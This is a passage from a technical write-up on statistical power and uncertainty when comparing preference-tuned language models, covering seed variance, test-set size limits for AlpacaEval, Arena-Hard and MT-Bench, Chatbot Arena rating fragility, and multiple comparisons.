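In the running example, a τ of 2 points raises the standard error from 1.76 to 2.66 points and the p-value from 0.022 to 0.13. If the ensemble method's true win rate, averaged over many pairs of runs, is 54%, the probability of a significant result falls from 62% to 32%. A 2-point spread between judges would widen the interval by the same amount, and a claim that covers both other runs and other judges would have a standard error of 3.3 points.

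The team cannot estimate τ from its own data, because a single pair of runs doesn't show how much results vary between runs of the same method. It has to train more policies or use an estimate from someone who has.

### Runs per method

The planning formula is simplest when each run gets its own score, such as a win rate against a common reference or an accuracy on a benchmark. Let s be the standard deviation of these scores across runs of one method, and let it be the same for both methods. The difference between two averages of R runs each has a standard error of s√(2/R). As with prompts, a true difference D has to be 2.80 standard errors for 80% power, so

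$$R=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{D^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{D^2}$$

If the methods differ by exactly one standard deviation, each needs 16 runs. For 90% power, the constant is 21.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the 90%-power version of the calculation to a 35-billion-parameter model that its authors fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Confirming the largest effect the project had measured, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, and both numbers were more than the project had the resources for.

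The formula treats s as known. A team with a handful of runs has to estimate it from those runs, and the test then uses the t-distribution with 2(R − 1) degrees of freedom, which has a higher cut-off than 1.96. This matters a great deal with two or three runs and very little with ten:

| Runs per method | Cut-off in standard errors | Detectable difference if s is known | Detectable difference with a t-test |
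|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 2.80 s | 5.65 s |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.29 s | 3.07 s |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.77 s | 2.02 s |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.25 s | 1.32 s |
| 17 | 2.04 | 0.96 s | 0.99 s |

Most of the studies below used three runs per method, which is enough to detect only differences of about 3s or larger. For about five runs or more, adding one run to the formula's answer roughly accounts for the t-distribution.

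Three runs also give a very poor estimate of s. The Greek model's s of 4.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those endpoints, the formula gives 3 to about 400 runs per method for the 6.3-point effect, so "about 11" is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

### Unequal spread and collapsed runs

The two methods may vary by different amounts from seed to seed. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with three seeds per arm. One arm averaged 69.58% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points.

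The difference is 3.3 standard errors. The ordinary t-test pools the two spreads, uses four degrees of freedom, and gives p = 0.03. Welch's t-test doesn't assume equal spreads. It uses only about two degrees of freedom here, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three runs of the more variable method, and it gives p = 0.07. Welch's test is the safer default, since checking first whether the spreads differ doesn't help much. With three runs each, two equally variable methods would produce spreads this unequal about 6% of the time.

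Both tests assume that scores are roughly normally distributed, but scores after preference tuning are sometimes far from normal. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random with uncertainty-based selection of response pairs in online DPO, where a judge labels pairs sampled from the current policy during training. It used three seeds for each combination of model and judge. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on random pairs with a weak reward model as the judge, its win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give those figures.

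If a third of all runs collapse like this, a team that trains three has a 30% chance of seeing no collapse and reporting a tiny spread. The team would need eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. The Greek model's three scores, two near 76% and one near 69%, might also reflect an occasional failure more than ordinary scatter.

Collapses matter especially when testing remedies for reward overoptimization, since preventing them may be a remedy's main benefit. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs by uncertainty makes training more stable, because it avoided several collapses that occurred with random selection. But one collapse in three runs against none in three is no evidence of a difference, because a single collapse has to occur under one method or the other. On another dataset, results varied far more between runs with uncertainty-based selection. Showing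 that a remedy cuts the collapse rate from a third to zero would take about 19 runs per method for 80% power.

### Pairing runs

An analyst can pair a run of one method with a run of the other that shares its starting checkpoint, data order or both, and then take the difference within each pair. If the scores of paired runs have correlation r, the number of runs needed per method falls to 15.7(1 − r)s²/D². *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from DPO this way with five seeds. The gain averaged 0.089 on a question-answering score from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.010.

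Pairing R runs per method reduces the degrees of freedom from 2(R − 1) to R − 1. With three runs per method, the cut-off for significance rises from 2.78 to 4.30 standard errors, and pairing improves power only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.56. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.12 is enough.

Whether paired runs are correlated depends on what they share. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 separately pretrained models the same safety training, with two seeds each. Models that shared a pretrained starting point refused nearly the same prompts, while models pretrained on the same data with different seeds agreed noticeably less. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware gave a result barely more like the original than a run with a new seed, because rounding differences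 between machines were enough to make the runs diverge.

This was pretraining, which is much longer than preference tuning, but it is still a reason to prefer a shared checkpoint over a shared seed number. In reinforcement learning, two methods also soon begin sampling different responses, so the same seed no longer gives them the same random events. The evaluator can calculate the correlation, but with three pairs the estimate will be very rough.

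### Nine pairings from three runs

In a head-to-head design, a team with three policies from each method can judge every ensemble policy against every single-model policy. This gives nine win rates from six training runs. Write the win rate of ensemble run i against single-model run j as μ + a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>ij</sub>, where a and b measure how good each run turned out and c covers anything peculiar to that matchup. Averaging all nine gives a run variance of

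$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{9}$$

Three separate pairs would give (σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>²)/3. If matchup effects are small, the six extra pairings hardly reduce the run variance, because a lucky ensemble run raises all three of its win rates together. The extra judge calls do average out some noise in the verdicts, and they cost far less than training.

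Suppose the research team trains two more policies with each method and gets these win rates for the ensemble policies on the same 805 prompts:

| | Single-model run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble run 1** | 54.0% | 54.3% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| **Ensemble run 2** | 52.1% | 53.2% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| **Ensemble run 3** | 54.6% | 55.2% | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| **Average** | 53.6% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 53.2% |

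The ensemble is ahead in all nine comparisons. A t-test that treats them as independent gives a standard error of 0.51 points and p = 0.0003. The correct calculation uses the standard deviations of the row averages (1.18 points) and the column averages (1.31 points). It gives a standard error of √(1.18²/3 + 1.31²/3) = 1.02 points and, with four degrees of freedom, p = 0.04.

This still leaves out the choice of prompts, because a prompt list that favors ensembles would raise all nine win rates. If the shared prompt variance is 0.07, prompt choice contributes a standard error of √(0.07/805) = 0.93 points, which brings the combined standard error to 1.38 points. With the same four degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 49.3% to 57.0% and p is 0.08.

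The team can also get the combined standard error by resampling runs and prompts together:

1. Draw ensemble runs with replacement, and separately draw single-model runs.
2. Draw 805 prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every pairing.
3. Average the verdicts for the chosen runs on the chosen prompts, counting repeated runs and prompts as often as they were drawn.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

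Resampling whole runs keeps the three win rates of a lucky run together. If an evaluator instead pools all 7,245 verdicts and resamples them one by one, the interval is as narrow as the naive test's.

With so few runs, the procedure needs two adjustments. The first is to draw two runs from the three, because drawing three understates the run variance by a third on average. The second is to calculate the interval's half-width by multiplying the resampled standard error by the t cut-off, here 2.78. The middle 95% of the resampled averages is too narrow because it doesn't account for how imprecisely three runs estimate the spread. The standard error will tend to be a little too large, because resampling in both directions counts some of the verdict noise more than once.

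If prompts are plentiful, a simpler design gives each pair of runs its own prompts. The win rates are then independent, and an ordinary t-test on them accounts for every source of noise except the judge. With τ at 2 points, detecting an average win rate of 54% with 80% power takes six such pairs with 805 prompts each, for a total of 12 training runs and 4,830 judge calls.

Counting wins across all pairs of runs can overstate the evidence, because the pairs share runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a 0.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds each, and reports that all nine cross-pairs favor the new method. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits put one group entirely ahead of the other, so a rank test gives p = 0.10. Treating the nine wins as independent would give p = 0.004. No two-sided rank test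 can reach p < 0.05 with three runs per method. With four, p = 0.03 if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

The size of the gap is much better evidence in this case. The two methods differed by 4 to 5 points in the share of coding tasks solved, while each method's original run was within 0.15 points of the average of its two re-runs.

### Measured spread

Papers report the spread across seeds less often for win rates than for accuracy. The most useful figures for the running example come from Oh and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with models from the GPT-5 family as judges and compared each policy with its starting model. Average win rates ranged from 49% to 58%. Across six combinations of judge and selection rule, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 points and was typically 1.5.

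If two methods each vary by 1.5 points against a fixed opponent, a direct comparison between one run of each should vary by about 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Part of the measured spread is evaluation noise, because each retrained policy was judged on newly sampled responses with new verdicts. The 2 points assumed for the research team are therefore realistic, though perhaps slightly high.

The spread looks much smaller in *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Mistral-7B with a range of preference-tuning methods, using four seeds for each. On 805 prompts, the win rates had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.7 points. But the opponent was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and nearly all the win rates were between 95% and 98%, where they have little room to vary. In log-odds, 0.4 points at a win rate of 96% is the same shift as 2.6 points at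 50%.

In the same results, the new method's length-controlled win rate was 2.0 points above the best competitor's, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.4 for each. Four runs are easily enough to establish that difference. The new method also led on MT-Bench by 0.08 on a ten-point scale, with standard deviations of 0.05, but a t-test on those figures gives p of about 0.06, so four runs do not establish that lead at the 0.05 level.

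Accuracy results vary just as widely. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reruns only the last training stage from one shared checkpoint and gets accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on trivia questions. At the other extreme, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports benchmark gains of 9.8 to 15.2 times the standard deviation over three seeds, with the base model's weights held fixed.

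| Study | Training | Seeds | Measure | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO, 7B model, GPT-5-family judges | 3 | Win rate, 49–58% | 0.1–2.7 points |
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO, 1.7B–3B models, reward-model judges | 3 | Win rate, 43–98% | 0.2–38.7 points |
| Yao and colleagues | Several methods, 7B model | 4 | Win rate, 86–98% | 0.3–0.7 points |
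| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7B model | 3 | Accuracy | 0.2 and 1.1 points |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Last stage only | 3 | Accuracy | 1.0 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning, 35B model | 3 | Accuracy | 4.4 points |

No single value of s fits all of these, and model size does not explain the differences. s also depends heavily on the metric. Across the three runs of the Greek model, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the typical length of the model's reasoning only ranged from 132 to 152 words, and it reasoned in Greek every time. A team therefore can't assume that a method with stable response lengths also has a stable win rate.

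Small studies that find no difference should be read with particular caution. Using a stronger reward model as the judge, Oh and colleagues measured win rates of 60.9% and 61.5% for the two selection rules on Qwen3-1.7B and described such differences as not meaningful. Win rates varied by about 2.6 points across seeds, so three runs per rule could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more. Their broader conclusion, that uncertainty-based selection isn't worth the extra computation, has better support because random selection was ahead by 4 to 7 points in all three comparisons with the GPT-5-family judges.

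### Reward-model seeds and policy seeds

If a team using RLHF trains R reward models and P policies on each, the average score has a variance of

$$\frac{s^2_{\text{reward}}}{R}+\frac{s^2_{\text{policy}}}{RP}$$

More policy runs on one reward model shrink only the second term. Longer pipelines add more terms. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, some models go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with each stage starting from the previous one's checkpoint. Changing only the last stage's seed leaves the random outcomes of the first two stages fixed.

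Each independent repetition of an ensemble method needs a whole new ensemble. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models per ensemble, so a repetition would need five new ones. Their main reinforcement-learning comparison averages three policy seeds, and the single-model baseline averages over the five members of the same ensemble. The design therefore measures how much individual reward models vary, but not how much results vary from one ensemble to the next. Ensembles probably vary less than individual models, since reducing that variation is part of the reason for using them.

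Their best-of-n experiments have no policy seeds because they don't train a policy. The model generates many responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The same 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard throughout, so these results come from ample prompts but only one judge.

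Coste and colleagues report a win rate of 63.0 ± 3.1% after reinforcement learning, which allows a rough check against seed noise. If the ensemble policy were another draw from the distribution that produced its five single-model opponents, its average lead over them would have a standard error of 3.1 × √(1 + 1/5), or 3.4 points. The observed lead over 50% is 13.0 points, or 3.8 standard errors, which gives p of about 0.02 with four degrees of freedom. This p-value assumes normally distributed scores. Without that assumption, using rank alone, the ensemble policy would come out best of six by chance one time in six.

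The large margins therefore probably exceed seed noise. The finer conclusions are less secure, because Coste and colleagues used one policy seed when they compared reward-model sizes, amounts of training data and strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They chose one seed because they had observed low variance in the main comparison. The single-seed results support the general pattern, but a small gap between two kinds of ensemble at one setting could easily change with another seed.

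The low variance was also found with just one 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Oh and colleagues saw runs collapse with similar-sized or slightly larger models. A win rate can also mislead when the judge is the reward model used in training. In one of their Gemma-2B runs, the policy eventually gave empty responses to all 16 tracked prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%.

Comparing reward-model seeds is also unlikely to reveal mistakes that come from pretraining. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, and differed only in the order of their training data and the initial values of the small layer that outputs the reward, so they probably share any such mistakes. Chang and colleagues did not study reward models, but they found that pretraining seeds change a model's refusals more than later seeds do, which suggests that the shared error could be large.

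### When more runs cost too much

Training a large model 16 times to check a 2-point improvement is usually impractical. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pretraining comparisons at its scale rarely repeat runs with independent seeds, and cites work on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with one run per method. The study uses three seeds for most models up to 3.1 billion parameters. In one configuration, two of the three runs converged and one diverged, so a team that had trained only the diverging seed would have rejected that configuration.

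Preference tuning costs much less than pretraining, so the objection is weaker for it. Where the objection does apply, a team can repeat the comparison with a smaller model and use the spread across runs as an estimate of τ for the large one. This is better than assuming that τ is zero, but it is a guess that the spread will be similar in the large model. In the results of Oh and colleagues, the spread differed greatly between models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters under the same judge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* likewise treats its 7.7-point range as an assumption when applying it to other model families.

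Repeating only the last stage from a shared checkpoint also takes little compute, but the spread it measures is conditional on that checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* describes its own spread this way. This may be enough for a team that will always apply its method to that one checkpoint. If the team recommends the method to others, it should use several starting checkpoints, even with only one run from each.

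Many teams already train models that could serve as repetitions but don't count them as such. The Greek project trained 15 models with various data mixtures, and most of the differences between individual models were smaller than the range across seeds. But when the researchers compared all the models that had gone through a second training phase with all those that had not, they found a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). No comparison between two individual models in the project could have established an effect of that size. Pooling models this way works only if the other variations are spread evenly across the two groups and the team counts every run, including those that went badly.

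A team with one run per method can still make a claim about its checkpoints. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, accepts single seeds for limited measurements but not as evidence of a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. Variation between training runs doesn't matter to someone choosing which of two finished models to deploy, because the checkpoints will not change. The research team could publish its ensemble policy and report the 54.0% win rate with its original interval. But to recommend ensembles to other developers based on that result, it would have to assume that τ is close to zero.

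## Re-analysis of public comparisons: what existing test sets can resolve

Most papers on preference tuning report win rates on the same few public test sets, so few teams choose how many prompts they use. The size of the test set limits which differences a team can detect, however many models it trains.

### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) evaluated a variant of DPO on three popular test sets. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts from five earlier collections. The original Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving requests. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question.

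On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, the judge usually sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, so the standard score isn't a win rate. An evaluator can still use the prompts of all three for head-to-head comparisons. With one verdict per prompt and no ties, the binomial formula gives these limits:

| Test set | Prompts | Standard error | Minimum detectable margin |
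|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Arena-Hard (original) | 500 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 5.6 points | 15.7 points |

On MT-Bench, a model needs a true win rate of about 66% before a test is likely to detect that it is better. Judging both turns gives 160 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each conversation form a cluster. If their correlation is 0.5, the required win rate falls to 13.6 points above 50%. Even if the verdicts were independent, it would fall only to 11.1 points above 50%.

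Researchers still use all three sets in 2026, though not always in the same form. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Arena-Hard-v2.0, whose 750 prompts lower the limit to 5.1 points. Ayyagari compared models against AlpacaEval's GPT-4 reference, while Yao and colleagues used the much older text-davinci-003. Both used 805 prompts, but their win rates aren't comparable because the opponents differ.

### The published standard errors

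AlpacaEval publishes a standard error with each win rate. Meng and colleagues list these values, which range from 0.7 to 1.4 points, as standard deviations of the win rate. For SimPO's Llama-3-Instruct model, with a 40.5% win rate, the published value is 1.4 points and the binomial formula gives 1.7. The published value is lower because AlpacaEval 2 averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses.

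One of the listed standard errors must be a mistake. It is 1.1 points for a model with a win rate of 6.2%, but 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard error above 0.85 points.

The Arena-Hard intervals are harder to explain. The same Llama-3 model scores 33.8%, with a 95% interval from 32.0% to 35.9%. The binomial interval for 500 prompts is more than twice as wide, from about 29.7% to 37.9%. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, it would take roughly 2,300 independent verdicts to produce the published interval. Partial credit for close verdicts may explain some of the difference in width. The rest probably comes from treating several verdicts on one prompt as independent, in which case the published intervals are too narrow.

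The SimPO results also leave out the correlation between the verdicts on two trained models, which a reader would need to calculate the standard error of the difference between the models' win rates.

### SimPO's gains over DPO

DPO needs a frozen copy of the starting model during training. SimPO doesn't use this copy and trains on the average log-probability per token of each response, which reduces the incentive to write longer responses. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

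The 6.4-point gain is length-controlled, but the results include no standard error for length-controlled win rates, so the table below uses raw win rates. For each gain, it shows the minimum detectable difference when the correlation between the two models' verdicts is 0.5 and when it is zero. The Arena-Hard minimums use binomial standard errors because the published intervals look too narrow.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval gain | Detectable | Arena-Hard gain | Detectable |
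|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.3 points | 3.1–4.4 | 6.2 points | 4.3–6.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 9.9 points | 3.8–5.4 | 4.7 points | 4.9–6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4.8 points | 3.2–4.6 | 7.5 points | 5.0–7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 2.6 points | 3.9–5.5 | 1.2 points | 5.9–8.3 |

Five of the eight gains exceed both limits. The two gains for Llama-3-8B instruct, the strongest starting model, are well below both. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the 2.6-point gain on AlpacaEval has a p-value of about 0.06, and the 1.2-point gain on Arena-Hard could easily be noise.

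The paper claims that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms" existing methods, but its results tables don't include paired tests between methods or the spread across training seeds. The four starting models can serve as rough replications, because each comparison required new training runs. A t-test on the four raw AlpacaEval gains gives p = 0.03. The length-controlled gains vary less, from 3.8 to 6.4 points, and give p = 0.003. The Arena-Hard gains give p = 0.04.

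This consistency is better evidence for the method than any single comparison in the table, but it is still limited. All four comparisons use the same prompts and judge, and the starting models are not a random sample.

The advantage also depends on the training data. When Meng and colleagues relabeled the Llama-3 instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval, and SimPO led by 5.5 points only after length control. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO scored 58.9% on Arena-Hard, and SimPO scored between 58.3% and 59.1% depending on the learning rate.

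On MT-Bench, SimPO led DPO by at most 0.3 rating points, and Meng and colleagues suggest that small differences on this benchmark may be random. If the gap between two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, 80 questions are enough to reliably detect an average gap of about 0.6 points.

### Seeds without new prompts

Yao and colleagues report the spread across training seeds, which is missing from SimPO's tables. Their new method led by 2.0 points in length-controlled win rate, far more than that spread.

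But every run used the same 805 prompts, so the spread across seeds does not reflect variation from the choice of prompts. If both win rates are near 96%, an unpaired comparison of two single models on 805 prompts can reliably detect only gaps of about 2.7 points or more. Averaging over seeds and pairing the prompts would both lower this threshold, so the lead may well hold on new prompts. Confirming that would take a prompt-by-prompt analysis.

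By contrast, with a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, detecting the same study's 0.08-point lead on MT-Bench would take about 4,900 questions.

### How many human votes a comparison needs

The same calculation applies to human votes. In the public Chatbot Arena data that Lee used, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Their median margin was 32.1 points, and 26 votes would give 90% power to detect a margin of that size.

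Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 10 points. Detecting a 10-point margin with 90% power takes about 263 votes. The median margin among the six pairs was 7.2 points, which takes 506 votes to detect with the same power.

The 34 pairs are a selected sample. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, so near-ties may be more common among all pairs. The sample is also small, so the 95% Wilson interval for 6 near-ties out of 34 (17.6%) is wide, from 8% to 34%. Even that interval assumes the pairs are independent, although many share a model. Two policies trained from the same checkpoint will usually be closer in quality than two models on a public leaderboard, so a research team should expect near-ties much more often than 17.6% of the time.

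Lee also finds near-ties in 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of pairs on a platform for judging code. These shares are less reliable because they include comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good models would show a margin above 10 points about a third of the time, and a pair with a large true margin could look like a near-tie.

### Curated prompts

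Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect. Among pairs of models with enough votes on both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena (median 0.102) as on MT-Bench (median 0.066).

This comparison favors MT-Bench. Nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt has a single vote, so its win rate is 0 or 1, and the variance between prompts includes all the noise of individual votes. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and Lee counts the noise within questions separately, at 0.015. Adding it back to the MT-Bench variance lowers the ratio of the medians to about 1.3.

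Lee's margins don't clearly support the argument either. Among the well-sampled pairs, the median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and 3 of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near-ties. With 50 votes per pair, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but the Arena results in that comparison appear to include many more pairs than the original 34. Curated prompts may still help, but these data are weak evidence that they do.

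### Why clever allocation of votes rarely helps

An evaluator might hope to save votes by spending them on the prompts where the models differ most. Lee explains why this seldom works. Let prompts of type i, such as coding questions or letters, make up a share w<sub>i</sub> of all prompts, and let δ<sub>i</sub> be the true margin on that type. For small margins, N<sub>i</sub> votes provide about 2N<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>² of evidence against equality. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much better the true win rate predicts the votes than 50% does. The total evidence satisfies

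$$2\sum_i N_i\delta_i^2 = 2\sum_i \frac{N_i}{w_i}\,w_i\delta_i^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\min_i\!\left(\frac{N_i}{w_i}\right)\sum_i w_i\delta_i^2$$

The evaluator doesn't know in advance which types have the large margins. In the worst case, the whole difference lies in the type that received the fewest votes relative to its share, and the total then equals the right-hand side. Giving each type votes in proportion to its share makes N<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>i</sub> equal across types, which gives the highest guaranteed total.

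If most of the difference lies in a few types, the evaluator can do better by testing every type briefly and using the remaining votes on the most promising ones. When Lee tried this by resampling existing votes, it did not raise the average power on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, the average power over 15 model pairs rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, but even a test between equally good models would be significant 5% of the time.

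The two-stage test also excludes the prompt types on which the models are close, so a significant result shows that the models differ on some prompts but not which one has the higher win rate on the original mix.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena has too many models for every pair to receive hundreds of votes. Its operators combine all the votes in a Bradley-Terry model, in which a model i with strength θ<sub>i</sub> beats model j with probability

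$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most likely. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the fitting procedure. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts as two wins for the preferred model. The predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so the operators fix Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 points and place the other models relative to it.

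Each model's interval is the middle 95% of the ratings it gets when the votes are resampled and the whole rating model is refit many times. The interval shows the uncertainty in that model's distance from the model whose rating is fixed, but gives little direct information about the distance between two other models.

Suppose two models have ratings of 1,260 and 1,250, each with a 95% interval of ±6 points. The intervals overlap, but if the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, so the difference is significant. If their correlation is 0.5, it runs from 4 to 16. An analyst who has the votes can calculate the gap between the two ratings in each resample instead of guessing the correlation.

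A statistically significant gap can still be very small. These ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 10-point lead therefore predicts a win rate of only 51.4%, and a 54% win rate corresponds to about 28 points. The prediction also relies on votes against other models, so it can be wrong for a direct comparison when preferences are not transitive. Intervals of this kind do not account for selection, such as a developer testing several private versions and publishing the best.

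The operators also publish approximate ranks based on the interval endpoints. Models with overlapping intervals can share a rank, which avoids false precision but can hide differences that a direct test would find.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms each reported change, but the search can miss smaller sets, so a ranking could still be fragile even if the search finds no way to change it.

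| Data | Votes removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the human Arena data, two GPT-4 versions ranked first and second. In the two influential votes, one of them lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one lowers the loser's rating much more than a loss to an equal would. Removing these two votes made the GPT-4 versions swap places.

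Sensitivity to the removal of two votes is a different weakness from sampling error. A confidence interval shows how much the result would vary with another random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the two votes that mattered most, but removing two at random from the 57,477 would almost never change the leader.

More votes reduce sampling error but not this fragility. Suppose one model wins 50.2% of a million votes. Its margin is four standard errors above zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet it leads by only 4,000 votes, and removing slightly more than that number of its wins, or just over 0.4% of the data, would reverse the result. With ten times as many votes and the same win rate, the share would still be slightly more than 0.4%.

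In the running example, removing 10 of the ensemble policy's 435 wins would raise the p-value above 0.05, but reversing its lead would require removing 66. The statistical significance of the difference is therefore much more fragile than the ensemble policy's lead on this prompt list.

A fragile ranking mainly shows that the leaders are close, not that the influential votes were mistakes, so the practical response is to stop treating first and second place as different. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Arena because experts judged carefully designed questions. Their comparison can't separate this explanation from the effect of having fewer models. Their MT-Bench data include only six models, while the Arena data include at least 45, and neighboring models on a crowded leaderboard are likely to be closer together.

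### Power and reporting in published studies

Small test sets were a problem long before language models served as judges. In 2020, Card and colleagues collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. These included 57 claims of an improvement over the best earlier result. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest gain a test set can reliably detect. For MRPC, one of the three, with 1,725 test items, that minimum was 1.62 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.63. On the larger sets, the average claimed gain was above the minimum.

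Overall, they estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with at least 80% power. The figure is rough because they had to predict how often the competing models agreed. Most of the papers did not report a significance test on the test set, so readers could not check directly.

Studies with human raters were no better at detecting small differences. Card and colleagues reviewed 117 experiments from 41 papers at the EMNLP 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, usually with three ratings per item. For 34%, the papers did not report the number of ratings per item. In simulations with realistic variation among raters and items, an experiment with 100 items and three raters could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

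Comparable counts for preference-tuning papers from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Messing's 2026 survey of ten benchmarks and three annotation studies gives some idea of what benchmarks report. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish intervals that account for uncertainty from the choice of items. None of the ten benchmarks separates out variation from prompt wording, temperature or interactions between such choices.

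## Many benchmarks, few reported: multiple comparisons and selective reporting

The research team in the running example ran ten evaluations of its two policies, and the 54.0% win rate comes from one of them. If the team chose that evaluation as its main test before it had any results, the p-value of 0.022 needs no adjustment. If it instead reported the best of the ten results, there were ten opportunities for a significant result to arise by chance.

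### False positives in ten tests

Suppose the two policies are equally good on every evaluation. A single test with a threshold of 0.05 avoids a false positive 95% of the time, and k independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95<sup>k</sup>. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore

$$1-0.95^k$$

If no evaluation has a true difference, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for 20. The probability that the smallest of ten independent p-values is at or below the team's own value of 0.022 is 1 − 0.978<sup>10</sup>, or 20%.

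### How much the best result exaggerates

If the policies are equally good and each evaluation uses 805 prompts, the ten win rates scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.76 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the ten win rates averages about 52.7%.

| Evaluations | Largest draw, in standard errors | Average lead of the best one |
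|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.4 points |

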